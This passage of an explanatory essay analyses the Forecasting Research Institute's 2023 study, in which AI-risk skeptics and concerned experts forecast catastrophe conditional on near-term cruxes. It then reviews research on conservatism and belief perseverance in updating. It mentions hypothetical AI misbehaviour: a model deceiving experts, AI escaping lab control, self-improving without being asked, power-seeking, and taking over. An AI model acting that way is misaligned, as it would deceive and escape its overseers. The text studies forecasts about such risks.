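Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect of the ARC Evals question with Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a worried participant. FRI ranked all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a worried participant by the share of their disagreement that the question would remove, and Blake and Yael were in the middle.

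| | P(U) today | P(C) | P(U) if C happens | P(U) if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | 22.7 points | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Both forecasters would become more worried if METR made the finding, but Blake only slightly. The gap between their forecasts would therefore widen after a "yes" and narrow after a "no", so the expected change in the gap depends on how likely each answer is.

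FRI combines the two forecasters' probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's 15% corresponds to odds of 0.176 (0.15 divided by 0.85), and Yael's 31.5% to odds of 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which converts back to a probability of 22.17%. The geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would be 21.7% for "yes" and 76.3% for "no", which don't add up to 100%. Using the odds avoids this problem, as would an ordinary average of the probabilities, which gives a similar result for this pair (23.3%).

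With a 22.17% chance of a 30.3-point gap and a 77.83% chance of a 19.2-point gap, the expected gap is about 21.7 points. That is one point, or 4.6%, smaller than today's gap.

Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly different figure, 21.48 points, apparently because they mixed two scales. On the logarithmic measure in their appendix, the pair's disagreement is 0.493 today and an expected 0.466 afterwards, a reduction of 5.35%. Taking 5.35% off 22.7 points gives their 21.48, but a percentage reduction on a logarithmic scale can't be applied directly to a gap in percentage points. The correct figure in points is 21.7. The difference is small and doesn't affect FRI's rankings, which use the logarithmic measure.

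### Where the convergence comes from

The combined 22.17% is neither forecaster's opinion. Repeating the calculation with each person's own probability for the crux gives a different picture:

| Chance of the METR finding | Expected gap | Expected disagreement on FRI's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Blake's 15% | 20.9 points | 0.445 |
| Combined 22.17% | 21.7 points | 0.466 |
| Yael's 31.5% | 22.7 points | 0.494 |

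Yael's own estimates imply that the gap should stay at 22.7 points. On the logarithmic measure, she should expect the disagreement to grow very slightly, from 0.493 to 0.494. Only Blake should expect it to narrow substantially.

This follows from conservation of expected evidence. Yael's possible later estimates have to average 22.9% by her own weights, so she can't expect changes in her estimate to close the gap. She could expect it to close only if Blake were likely to become more worried, but his estimate would rise to 0.22% at most. Blake thinks Yael is overestimating the chance of the finding. By his weights, her later estimates average 21.1%, because he thinks she will probably get reassuring news that she doesn't fully expect.

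The convergence FRI calculated for this pair therefore comes from their disagreement over how likely the crux is. If both gave it a 31.5% chance and kept the same conditional estimates, the expected gap would hardly change. The question is still useful, because a "no" would bring Yael closer to Blake and a "yes" would suggest that Blake's 15% was too low. But a positive VOD isn't evidence that the two forecasters expect to agree more, or that Blake would accept Yael's argument if METR confirmed part of it.

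In FRI's example, by contrast, the 1% and 40% forecasters should each expect the other to move close to their own estimate. Under the worried forecaster's P(C), the skeptic's later estimates average almost 40%, because the skeptic would accept 90% after transformative growth. Under the skeptic's P(C), the worried forecaster's average falls to between 1% and 2%. The gap should therefore almost disappear under either P(C). A researcher can detect this kind of agreement by calculating the expected gap with each forecaster's P(C) and again with the combined figure, and checking whether it shrinks all three times.

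The same check helps with divergent cruxes. One of FRI's questions asked whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their probability of catastrophe had halved. Riley, a worried participant, started with a 30% probability of catastrophe. He or she gave the crux a 20% chance and would move to 15% if it happened and 33.8% if it didn't. Claire, a skeptic, started at 0.0000001%, gave the crux a 1% chance and would not move either way. Using their combined probability of 4.8% for the crux, the expected gap between them grows from 30 points to 32.9, so the crux counts as divergent. Using Riley's 20% instead, the expected gap stays at 30 points, and a "yes" would halve it. The predicted divergence again comes from their different forecasts of the crux.

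Raw VOD can also depend heavily on the number of zeros in a tiny estimate such as Claire's. Claire and Riley's disagreement is 2.6 on the logarithmic measure, but it would be 1.7 if Claire's figure were one in a million, which the skeptic who entered 0.0000001% later said they had meant. The gap is 30 points in both cases. Raw VOD would change by about a third, from −0.27 to −0.18, but the POM would only change from −10.3% to −10.8%. The percentage is therefore safer to compare than the raw score for pairs that include someone with a tiny estimate. Anyone can repeat these checks for the other pairs, because the study's code and data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, include each participant's conditional forecasts.

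## A full study from start to finish: skeptics and concerned experts in 2023

An adversarial collaboration is a study that people on opposite sides of a dispute carry out together. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, often with a neutral moderator present, and the two then agree in advance on what evidence should change either side's view. Scientists can often then collect that evidence, but in FRI's 2023 study most of it won't be available until 2030, so Blake, Yael and the other participants gave conditional forecasts instead.

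Rosenberg and colleagues published the full results in a 2024 report of more than 90 pages, which gives both groups' median forecasts on every question. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a 17-page article on the study in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis*. The subtitle changed from exploring the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration in the report to exploring its "limits" in the article.

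### Choosing the two sides

FRI recruited 11 skeptics from the XPT, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and they had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. For what it calls the concerned group, FRI wanted 11 people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy suggested the first names. FRI then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, including people at the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch.

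The labels "skeptic" and "concerned" exaggerate the difference in attitude. Gus, a skeptic, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and Blake objected that skeptics were concerned too. The two groups' forecasts also nearly overlapped when the study began, with the most worried skeptic putting the risk at 3% and the least worried concerned expert putting it at 4%.

### Eight weeks of argument

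The study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Part of the difference came from the skeptics' extra preparation. They read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk, and most of them attended three one-hour sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. FRI doesn't describe a similar course on the skeptics' arguments for the concerned group.

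Most of the discussion took place on a private forum, where moderators started threads on points of disagreement and occasionally stepped in when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-hour video call with someone from the other side. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI picked roughly 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into questions and asked participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each. This produced 33 quick questions. FRI then wrote four questions more carefully and asked participants to spend about an hour on each. These were the METR question, the questions on escalating warning shots (two AI disasters, the second larger) and economic growth by 2070, and one on whether the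 US government would adopt at least five of 12 AI policies that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had proposed. All but the growth question closely resemble quick questions, so the 37 questions cover only about 34 subjects.

### Forecasts before and after

Rosenberg and colleagues report these estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
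| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another skeptic's forecast rose only because of the typo in the original figure. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had become interested in AI risk. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

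Such studies often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that they or their adversary had updated their beliefs. Another 24% said that neither had, and 41% gave answers classed as "complicated".

FRI's groups also disagreed about a less extreme outcome, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median probability was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The skeptics considered this outcome more likely than existential catastrophe, but the groups still disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive.

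### The questions that mattered to each group

The tables below show five of the skeptics' more informative questions for 2030 and the concerned group's top five, in order of POM. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not match any one participant's answers. "Risk" means the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100.

For the skeptics, who started at 0.10%:

| Event by 2030 | P(C) | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | POM |
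|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| METR or a similar body finds the three dangerous abilities (one-hour version) | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| Top superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| A leading AI model proves able to deceive human experts for a sustained period | 5% | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
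| AI swings a democratic election intentionally and without human direction | 0.3% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.03% |

For the concerned group, which started at 25%:

| Event by 2030 | P(C) | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% |
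| METR finds the three dangerous abilities (ten-minute version) | 40% | 20% | 12% | 1.74% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 1.51% |
| METR or a similar body finds the three dangerous abilities (one-hour version) | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The question about economic growth by 2070 scored 8.93% with the concerned group but only 0.02% with the skeptics.

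Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it trusts would change their minds. The concerned group would give some weight to a change of mind among superforecasters (median POM 0.43%). The skeptics would mostly ignore one among alignment researchers, and seven of the nine who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. Gus explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, and "if they don't convince me now", they might not convince him by changing their minds either.

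Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants meant to copy their peers. More likely, participants thought that if people with good judgment had changed their minds by 2030, something important must have happened. That is sensible, but a skeptic who would follow the superforecasters hasn't said what would persuade them, so the crux is unfinished. The questions about lethal technology and solving alignment have the same weakness, because the first also depends on superforecasters' opinions and the second on the judgment of a panel chosen by the concerned side. A researcher who gets such an answer should ask what would persuade the people the participant trusts, then write a question about that.

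The remaining questions fit each side's arguments. Many skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, so they wanted to know whether technology that could do it was on the way. They also doubted that AI would seek power by default, and gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory. The concerned group mostly assumed dangerous AI was coming and wanted to know whether anyone could control it.

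### Six questions that changed almost nothing

Six quick questions had no value for the median member of either group:

- whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them
- whether Democrats would be at least twice as likely as Republicans, or the reverse, to call AI a top priority
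- whether AI on its own would write five review articles for respected journals and five top-ten apps
- whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence, the hypothesized tendency of intelligent agents to seek things like resources and survival whatever their final goals
- whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other scientists would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would behave this way

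The concerned group's median chance of mandatory testing was 80%, and the skeptics' was 10%. But neither group's median estimate of the risk depended on whether testing became mandatory, so the two groups could argue about this forecast without addressing their main disagreement.

A question can score zero even if its subject is important. Many participants saw no clear link between economic growth and AI risk, but some also pointed out that 4% growth would have precedents. A question with a much higher threshold might have scored better. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but Ume thought a demonstration would be easy to produce, and Wesley said the forecast depended entirely on who was judging. The METR question covers some of the same behavior with stricter criteria, and it was among the best in the study.

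### Each person's best question

The group medians hide some larger individual scores. Rosenberg and colleagues also found the single most informative question for each participant. The median POM of these questions was 5.29% for the concerned group and 9.53% for the skeptics, so at least half of each group had a question worth at least roughly 5% or 10%, respectively, of knowing the outcome for certain. These medians are two to eight times the POM of each group's best shared question, which means that different people expected different evidence to change their forecasts.

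The individual scores are probably too high, though, because choosing the best of three dozen questions for each person favors answers that rounding or carelessness happened to inflate. For disagreement between pairs of forecasters, the best questions could explain a median of only 5% to 6%. The 2024 report says at one point that a single near-term crux could explain 5–10% of the disagreement between the groups, but that range describes individual forecasters' own uncertainty.

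### Red flags and green flags

FRI also ignored the chances of the events and looked at how far each would move the estimates. Besides red flags, it identified "green flags", events that would make a group much less worried. The medians for some of both were:

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: P(C) | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: P(C) | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI disasters, the second larger (one-hour version) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
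| AI swings a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Major powers go to war | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 5% | 0.05% | 12% | 10% |
| Governments enforce a pause in AI development for at least six months | 3% | 0.09% | 5% | 9% |
| Theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| A capable language model will never describe violence, whatever the input | 5% | 0.1% | 10% | 8% |

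The two groups thought a theoretical solution to alignment was equally likely. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2% and leave the skeptics' unchanged. A six-month pause would also reassure the concerned group far more than the skeptics. The skeptics' strongest green flag was a collapse in investment, which fits their view that AI will probably become very powerful eventually but may not have time to cause extinction before 2100.

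The table includes the question about a language model that never describes violence, even though several concerned participants said they cared little about violent text. The question also required robust theoretical grounds for believing that the model would never fail, and Ume thought this would take very advanced methods for understanding what happens inside a model. If researchers could guarantee one kind of behavior, they might be able to guarantee others.

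### Questions that would narrow or widen the gap

One of the two versions of the METR question was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. The next most common strongest crux, for only seven pairs, was whether AI would write and release better AI software without being asked. The question with the second-highest median VOD was whether the computing power needed for a leading result in a major field of AI would fall by a factor of 100 within a month. Nearly everyone saw such a drop as a bad sign because it would suggest that AI had learned to improve itself.

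As with Blake and Yael, most of the convergence expected from the METR question comes from a "no". Both groups thought a "no" more likely, and it would lower the concerned group's estimates, so Rosenberg and colleagues warn against imagining that the two groups would meet in the middle. The expected reduction in disagreement varies greatly from pair to pair. It is 5% for Blake and Yael, but 23% for Flint, a skeptic who gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, who gave it 55%. A few other pairs would end up further apart.

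After the question about alignment researchers, the question with the most divergent median POM was whether the US would adopt at least four of Muehlhauser's 12 policies. Learning the answer would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 7%. Everyone in the concerned group would be less worried if the US adopted at least four, and their median forecast of this was 65%. The skeptics' was 15%, and the median skeptic would not update on the answer. FRI's combined probability falls between the two groups' forecasts, so it implies a higher chance than the concerned group expects that the US will adopt fewer than four, which would make that group more worried.

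### How much of the ranking is noise

The bootstrap is the standard way to test whether a few people's answers have decided a ranking. A researcher draws 11 names at random from the group, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ranking as if those were the participants. If a question usually ranks near the top across thousands of draws, its high rank probably doesn't depend on a few people's answers. In their uncertainty analysis, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the leading questions stayed fairly high, but that chance could explain many of the other differences in rank.

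In the published scores, the median skeptic's VOI for 18 of the 37 questions was zero or so close to it that the difference probably came from computer rounding, so any order among those 18 is meaningless. The two versions of the METR question have nearly identical wording, but for the skeptics, the one-hour version ranked eighth by median VOI and the ten-minute version ranked 17th, with a score more than 100 times lower. For the concerned group, the two versions ranked fourth and fifth.

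The 49 pairs are also weaker evidence than 49 independent pairs would be, because the 121 pairs come from only 22 people. Each skeptic belongs to 11 pairs, so three skeptics with strong views on the METR question could have accounted for all 33 pairs that the one-hour version won.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

FRI tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first, which critics of the XPT had proposed, was that the participants hadn't engaged enough, that the experts were the wrong ones, or that neither side understood the other's arguments.

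At the end of the study, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The summaries largely matched. Both groups said the skeptics' case rested on how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everyone, the lack of real-world evidence and people's ability to respond to danger. Both said the concerned group's case rested on rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and competition that makes developers careless. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, though three concerned participants were dissatisfied.

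The 2024 report calls this "moderate" evidence against the first explanation in its summary and "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can list an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study also noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the first claim on that group's own list, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

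### Did they disagree about the next few years?

The groups don't agree much more when they suppose that an event has happened, so different expectations for 2030 don't explain the dispute. If METR found the three dangerous abilities, the median skeptic would put the risk at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. In FRI's table of medians, the most alarming single answer would raise the skeptics' estimate to 1.3%, which is still below the 2% that the concerned group would give after the most reassuring one.

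Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons besides the limit on how far skeptics can expect to move. Seven years may be too short to reveal much about the next 77. The study may have missed better questions, and participants may have imagined different events when they read the same question. FRI invited readers to propose stronger cruxes.

### Did they disagree about the longer term?

The long-range forecasts overlapped more than the headline figures suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of severe harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. The medians were:

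| When AI causes one of these harms | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the skeptics put the chance of severe harm at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. (The skeptics' first three figures add up to about 40% rather than 30%, because medians don't have to be consistent with one another.) The concerned group expected most of the danger this century, while the skeptics spread it over the whole millennium. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

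The groups' totals were similar, but they feared different outcomes. For this century, the concerned group's medians were 12% for AI causing extinction intentionally and 3% for AI causing it unintentionally, compared with 0.02% and 0.01% for the skeptics. The skeptics' median for a large fall in well-being because people misused AI was 4%, twice the concerned group's. Some of the apparent agreement therefore comes from putting extinction and widespread misery in the same category. Also, no one has a track record of forecasting events 800 years away.

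Skeptics gave several reasons why AI could think better than people by 2100 but not take over for centuries. Some important tasks might be hard to automate, as driving had been. Physical skills might take much longer to develop than intellectual ones. Societies might decide against using the most powerful systems, or find them too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

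The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Gus thought it might be as happy doing pure mathematics as wiping out humanity. Other skeptics argued that violence and deception have drawbacks, and that systems trained on human data would absorb human values. Stella, from the concerned group, replied that a system can imitate people in training while working differently inside, so it may not behave like them in a new situation. Xander argued that an AI with almost any large goal would have a use for the resources people depend on. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that differing views on timing and AI goals account for much of the long-term disagreement. The participants' explanations support this, but FRI did not ask for the conditional forecasts needed to measure how much each contributes.

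### Did they reason differently about everything?

The fourth explanation is that the groups differ in how they think about the future in general. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to focus on how many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

Teshi, a concerned participant, described the result as two ways of multiplying probabilities. Skeptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five steps, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. Concerned forecasters list what must go right for humanity to survive, and five steps with the same chances put the risk at about 97%. Neither calculation is wrong, but the first assumes that humanity survives if any step fails, and the second assumes that it dies out. No event in 2030 will show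 which list to start with.

Rosenberg and colleagues base this explanation on comments and calls and did not test it on another subject. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that trusting long theoretical arguments counts as a general worldview only if the concerned group also trusts them on other questions. Otherwise, it could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. A second reader thought the difference might come from the dispute itself, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen. The first reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whoever has to make them. FRI suggests running the same kind of study on a different controversy, which would help separate these possibilities.

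### Limits of the study

FRI chose the groups because they disagreed about AI risk, so the gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts or forecasters are in general. The study also can't show that knowing more about AI makes people more worried, both because of this selection and because the groups differed in profession, forecasting experience and social circle.

Open Philanthropy funded the study and was also involved in running it. Its staff recommended or approved the concerned group's experts, suggested some of the skeptics' reading and supplied one of the guest specialists. Under the study's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. This doesn't show that the funder influenced anyone's forecasts, but a concerned group recruited another way might have worried about different events and named different cruxes.

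The largest gap in the data is that FRI asked about one crux at a time. By 2030, participants will know the answers to nearly all of the questions, and many of those answers will be related. For example, AI is more likely to write better AI without being asked in a world where METR also finds dangerous abilities, so learning that both had happened might move a forecaster only slightly more than learning of one. Or several warning signs together might persuade a skeptic who could explain away any one of them. Superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* suggested this when they multiplied their average estimate by 10.7 for four events at once. To find out, FRI would have had to ask at least some participants about combinations, starting with the few events that mattered most to them.

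## Allowing for conservatism and belief perseverance

A forecaster's answers can be perfectly consistent with one another and still understate how far the evidence should move her. In laboratory experiments since the 1960s, people who saw clear evidence about a simple question have usually changed their estimates in the right direction, but not by enough. Psychologists call this conservatism. In a related error, called belief perseverance, people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. FRI's scores use participants' reported updates without adjustment, which raises the question of how large an allowance for these errors would be and whether anyone could justify it.

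### Twelve chips from a bag

Ward Edwards, one of the psychologists who began this research, gave the standard example in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968, reissued 2013). One bag holds 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Somebody picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, eight red and four blue. How likely are the chips to have come from the mostly red bag?

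Most people say 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the eight red ones, and the remaining four red chips raise the odds from even to about 30 to 1. An answer of 70% would be correct after drawing a single red chip.

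People go wrong partly because they look at the proportion of red chips, when only the surplus of red chips over the others matters. Two reds in two draws are as informative as 51 reds in 100, though they feel much stronger. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, describes a test of this by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two thirds of the cards in one deck carried a certain mark, and one third in the other. Different groups learned that 4 of 6 cards drawn had the mark, or 8 of 12, or 40 of 60. The correct probabilities that the cards came from the first deck are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%.

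### An exponent for underreaction

Economists usually measure this error with the same exponent that Aina and colleagues used:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^c

An exponent *c* below 1 means underreaction, and one above 1 means overreaction. In Edwards's task the likelihood ratio is about 30, so an answer of 70% implies a *c* of 0.25 and an answer of 80% implies 0.41.

Benjamin's review, also published as a handbook chapter in 2019, combines the results of dozens of such experiments. The first four averages below come from experiments in which people saw all the draws together. The last comes from seven papers in which people gave a new estimate after each draw.

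| Type of experiment | Average exponent |
|---|---|
| All draws shown together | 0.20 |
| The same, with payment for accuracy | 0.38 |
| A single draw | 0.70 |
| A single draw, with payment for accuracy | 0.86 |
| Draws shown in sequence | 0.53 |

Underreaction is clearly the usual result, but its size varies too much for there to be a standard exponent. People underreact most when they have to take in a large sample at once. It is unclear which row of the table an AI crux belongs in. A report that METR has found the three dangerous abilities might count as a single draw. But a forecaster who waits until 2030 to consider seven years of AI news has a large sample to take in, and may underreact far more than if she had revised her estimate every month.

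The averages also combine people who update differently. In several of the experiments that Benjamin reviews, between a third and a half of participants did not change their estimates after a new draw. One paper attributed all of the underreaction to these participants, while others found that the rest underreacted too. Applying an average correction to everyone would therefore push some forecasters past the right answer and would not change the estimates of those who hadn't updated, because an exponent can't enlarge an update of zero.

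People also give too little weight to their starting probabilities, an error called base-rate neglect. Benjamin puts a second exponent on the starting odds and finds that it averages 0.60 when people see all the draws together and 0.88 when they see them in sequence. When a forecaster with a low estimate hears alarming news, underreacting to it leaves her new estimate too low, but base-rate neglect pushes it upward.

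### Why people underreact

One explanation is that people misjudge the evidence before they combine it. The chance of drawing eight reds and four blues is 23% from the mostly red bag and only 0.8% from the mostly blue one. Someone who thinks the second figure is 8% will judge the draws to be about three times as likely from the mostly red bag, instead of 30 times, and will reasonably answer 74%.

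Two small experiments from 1968, both described by Benjamin, support this. Cameron Peterson, Wesley DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 undergraduates how often samples of three, five and eight chips drawn from a bag would contain each possible number of red chips. The students were nearly right about samples of three, but they overestimated how often the larger samples would be lopsided. Their answers about which bag the chips came from were close to what Bayes's rule gives when applied to those mistaken estimates. Gloria Wheeler and Lee Roy Beach found much the same with 17 people who bet on the bags.

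But this can't be the whole explanation, because people underreact even to a single chip. Presumably anyone who has just read that a bag is 70% red knows that a chip drawn from it has a 70% chance of being red.

Alternatively, people may understand each chip but combine the chips badly, perhaps by averaging when they should multiply. Edwards later designed computer programs to do the multiplying, so that people only had to judge the pieces of evidence. A researcher can do the same for a crux by asking how often the event would occur in futures with and without a catastrophe, then calculating the update from the two answers.

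People may also doubt the setup. If someone thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the experimenter has rigged the draws to reveal nothing, she should answer about 85%, not 97%. Similarly, a skeptic who expects many announcements about dangerous AI to be exaggerated is right to discount them, and a researcher who corrected her answer for conservatism would be removing an opinion she holds for a reason.

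The last explanation is that people draw the right conclusion but avoid writing down numbers near 0% or 100%. A 1975 experiment by Donnell and DuCharme shows how hard it is to separate this explanation from the others. They told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and the underreaction disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But when the participants moved on to a new kind of problem that untrained people usually get right, they overreacted, because they had learned to give more extreme answers rather than to judge evidence better. Correcting forecasts with a fixed exponent could easily cause the same overreaction.

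### Weak evidence and strong evidence

*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that people were less conservative when each chip was less informative. Few researchers went on to test very weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) points out that Benjamin's appendix lists more than 500 variations on the symmetric version of the task, and that a draw favored the right answer by at least 60 to 40 in all of them. The apparent rule that people always underreact came from experiments with fairly strong evidence.

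Augenblick and colleagues tested a much wider range, with 16 strengths of evidence. They told 500 people online that a computer had chosen a green or a purple deck, with equal chances, and had drawn one card from it. The share of diamonds in one deck equalled the share of spades in the other. Depending on how much the decks differed, the card should have moved an estimate from 50% to anywhere between 50.5% and 95%. Five randomly chosen participants received bonuses that depended on their accuracy.

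People overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. The crossover came at a card that should have moved them from 50% to 64%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. They treated the very weakest cards as if they were twice as strong as they really were. This table shows the answers given by the curve that the researchers fitted to their results:

| Likelihood ratio | Correct answer | Answer on the fitted curve | Equivalent exponent |
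|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 61% | 1.1 |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 19 | 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

The curve raises the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the power 0.76 and multiplies the result by 0.88. Because this exponent applies to the logarithm, it is not comparable with the 0.76 that Aina and colleagues found for people who saw a real ball. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people have an imprecise sense of how strong a piece of evidence is, so they assume it is closer to average strength than it is. In support of this, participants who did worse on a short reasoning test made larger errors in both directions, and experience with the task reduced both kinds of error. When participants could pay to see cards, they bought too many that gave weak evidence and too few that gave strong evidence.

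Results from a card game with small stakes may not apply to experts, so Augenblick and colleagues also studied more than five million bets on sports and four million daily prices of stock index options. Nobody knows how strong each piece of news was in these markets, but overreaction can still be detected by comparing the sum of the squared changes in a probability with the fall in uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p). For someone who updates correctly, the two are equal on average. A forecast that moves from 25% to 35% and back has changed without becoming more certain, and a forecaster who often does this is overreacting.

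In both kinds of market, probabilities moved too much when the outcome was far off and the daily news was mostly weak, and too little when the outcome was close and the news was stronger. Distance from the outcome is only a rough proxy for the strength of the news, and market prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs. Still, the pattern matches the experiment. If it extends to forecasts about 2100, they should move too much in response to ordinary AI news and too little in response to a rare decisive event.

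No single correction could then suit every crux. Suppose the curve applied to FRI's participants, which is a large assumption. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the three dangerous abilities, which implies a likelihood ratio of about ten, and the curve would raise the 1% to 3.4%. Alice's rise from 20% to 28% implies a ratio of less than 1.6, so the curve would lower her 28% to about 27%. The two possible answers to one crux can also need opposite corrections, because a "yes" to an unlikely event is often strong evidence and a "no" is weak.

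### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Conservatism concerns how forecasters respond to new evidence, while belief perseverance concerns how they respond when evidence is discredited. For example, a laboratory might report that an AI system escaped its control and then discover that an employee had moved the files. A forecaster who raised their estimate from 5% to 8% because of the report should normally return to 5% after the correction.

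Experiments suggest that she may not. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, took a test of an unfamiliar skill, telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, then admitted that the results had been assigned at random before the test. Participants understood this, but those who had "succeeded" still rated their own ability higher than those who had "failed" did. Observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the admission, also continued to rate the "successful" participants higher. The beliefs generally disappeared only when the researchers also explained belief perseverance to the participants.

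Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, showed that the same thing happens with beliefs about the world, even when they rest on almost nothing. Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not. For half the students, the successful one was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one. The researchers then told most of the students that they had invented the cases. Afterwards, everyone estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters in general would choose the risky option on a test. The scores below, from the second of two experiments, are the first percentage minus the second:

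| | Saw the risk-taker succeed | Saw the cautious one succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were invented | +54 | −57 | 111 points |
| Told, after writing an explanation | +39 | −35 | 74 points |
| Told, without writing an explanation | +40 | −14 | 54 points |

About half of the gap remained after students learned that the evidence was fictitious, and two thirds remained among those who had first written down why the relationship might hold. Each cell had only ten students, and the effect of writing an explanation was not significant on this measure alone, though it was when the researchers combined it with two others. A plausible reason for the effect is that an explanation doesn't depend on the case that prompted it. For example, "Firefighters have to take risks to save people" sounds just as convincing after students learn that the firefighter in the story was made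 up.

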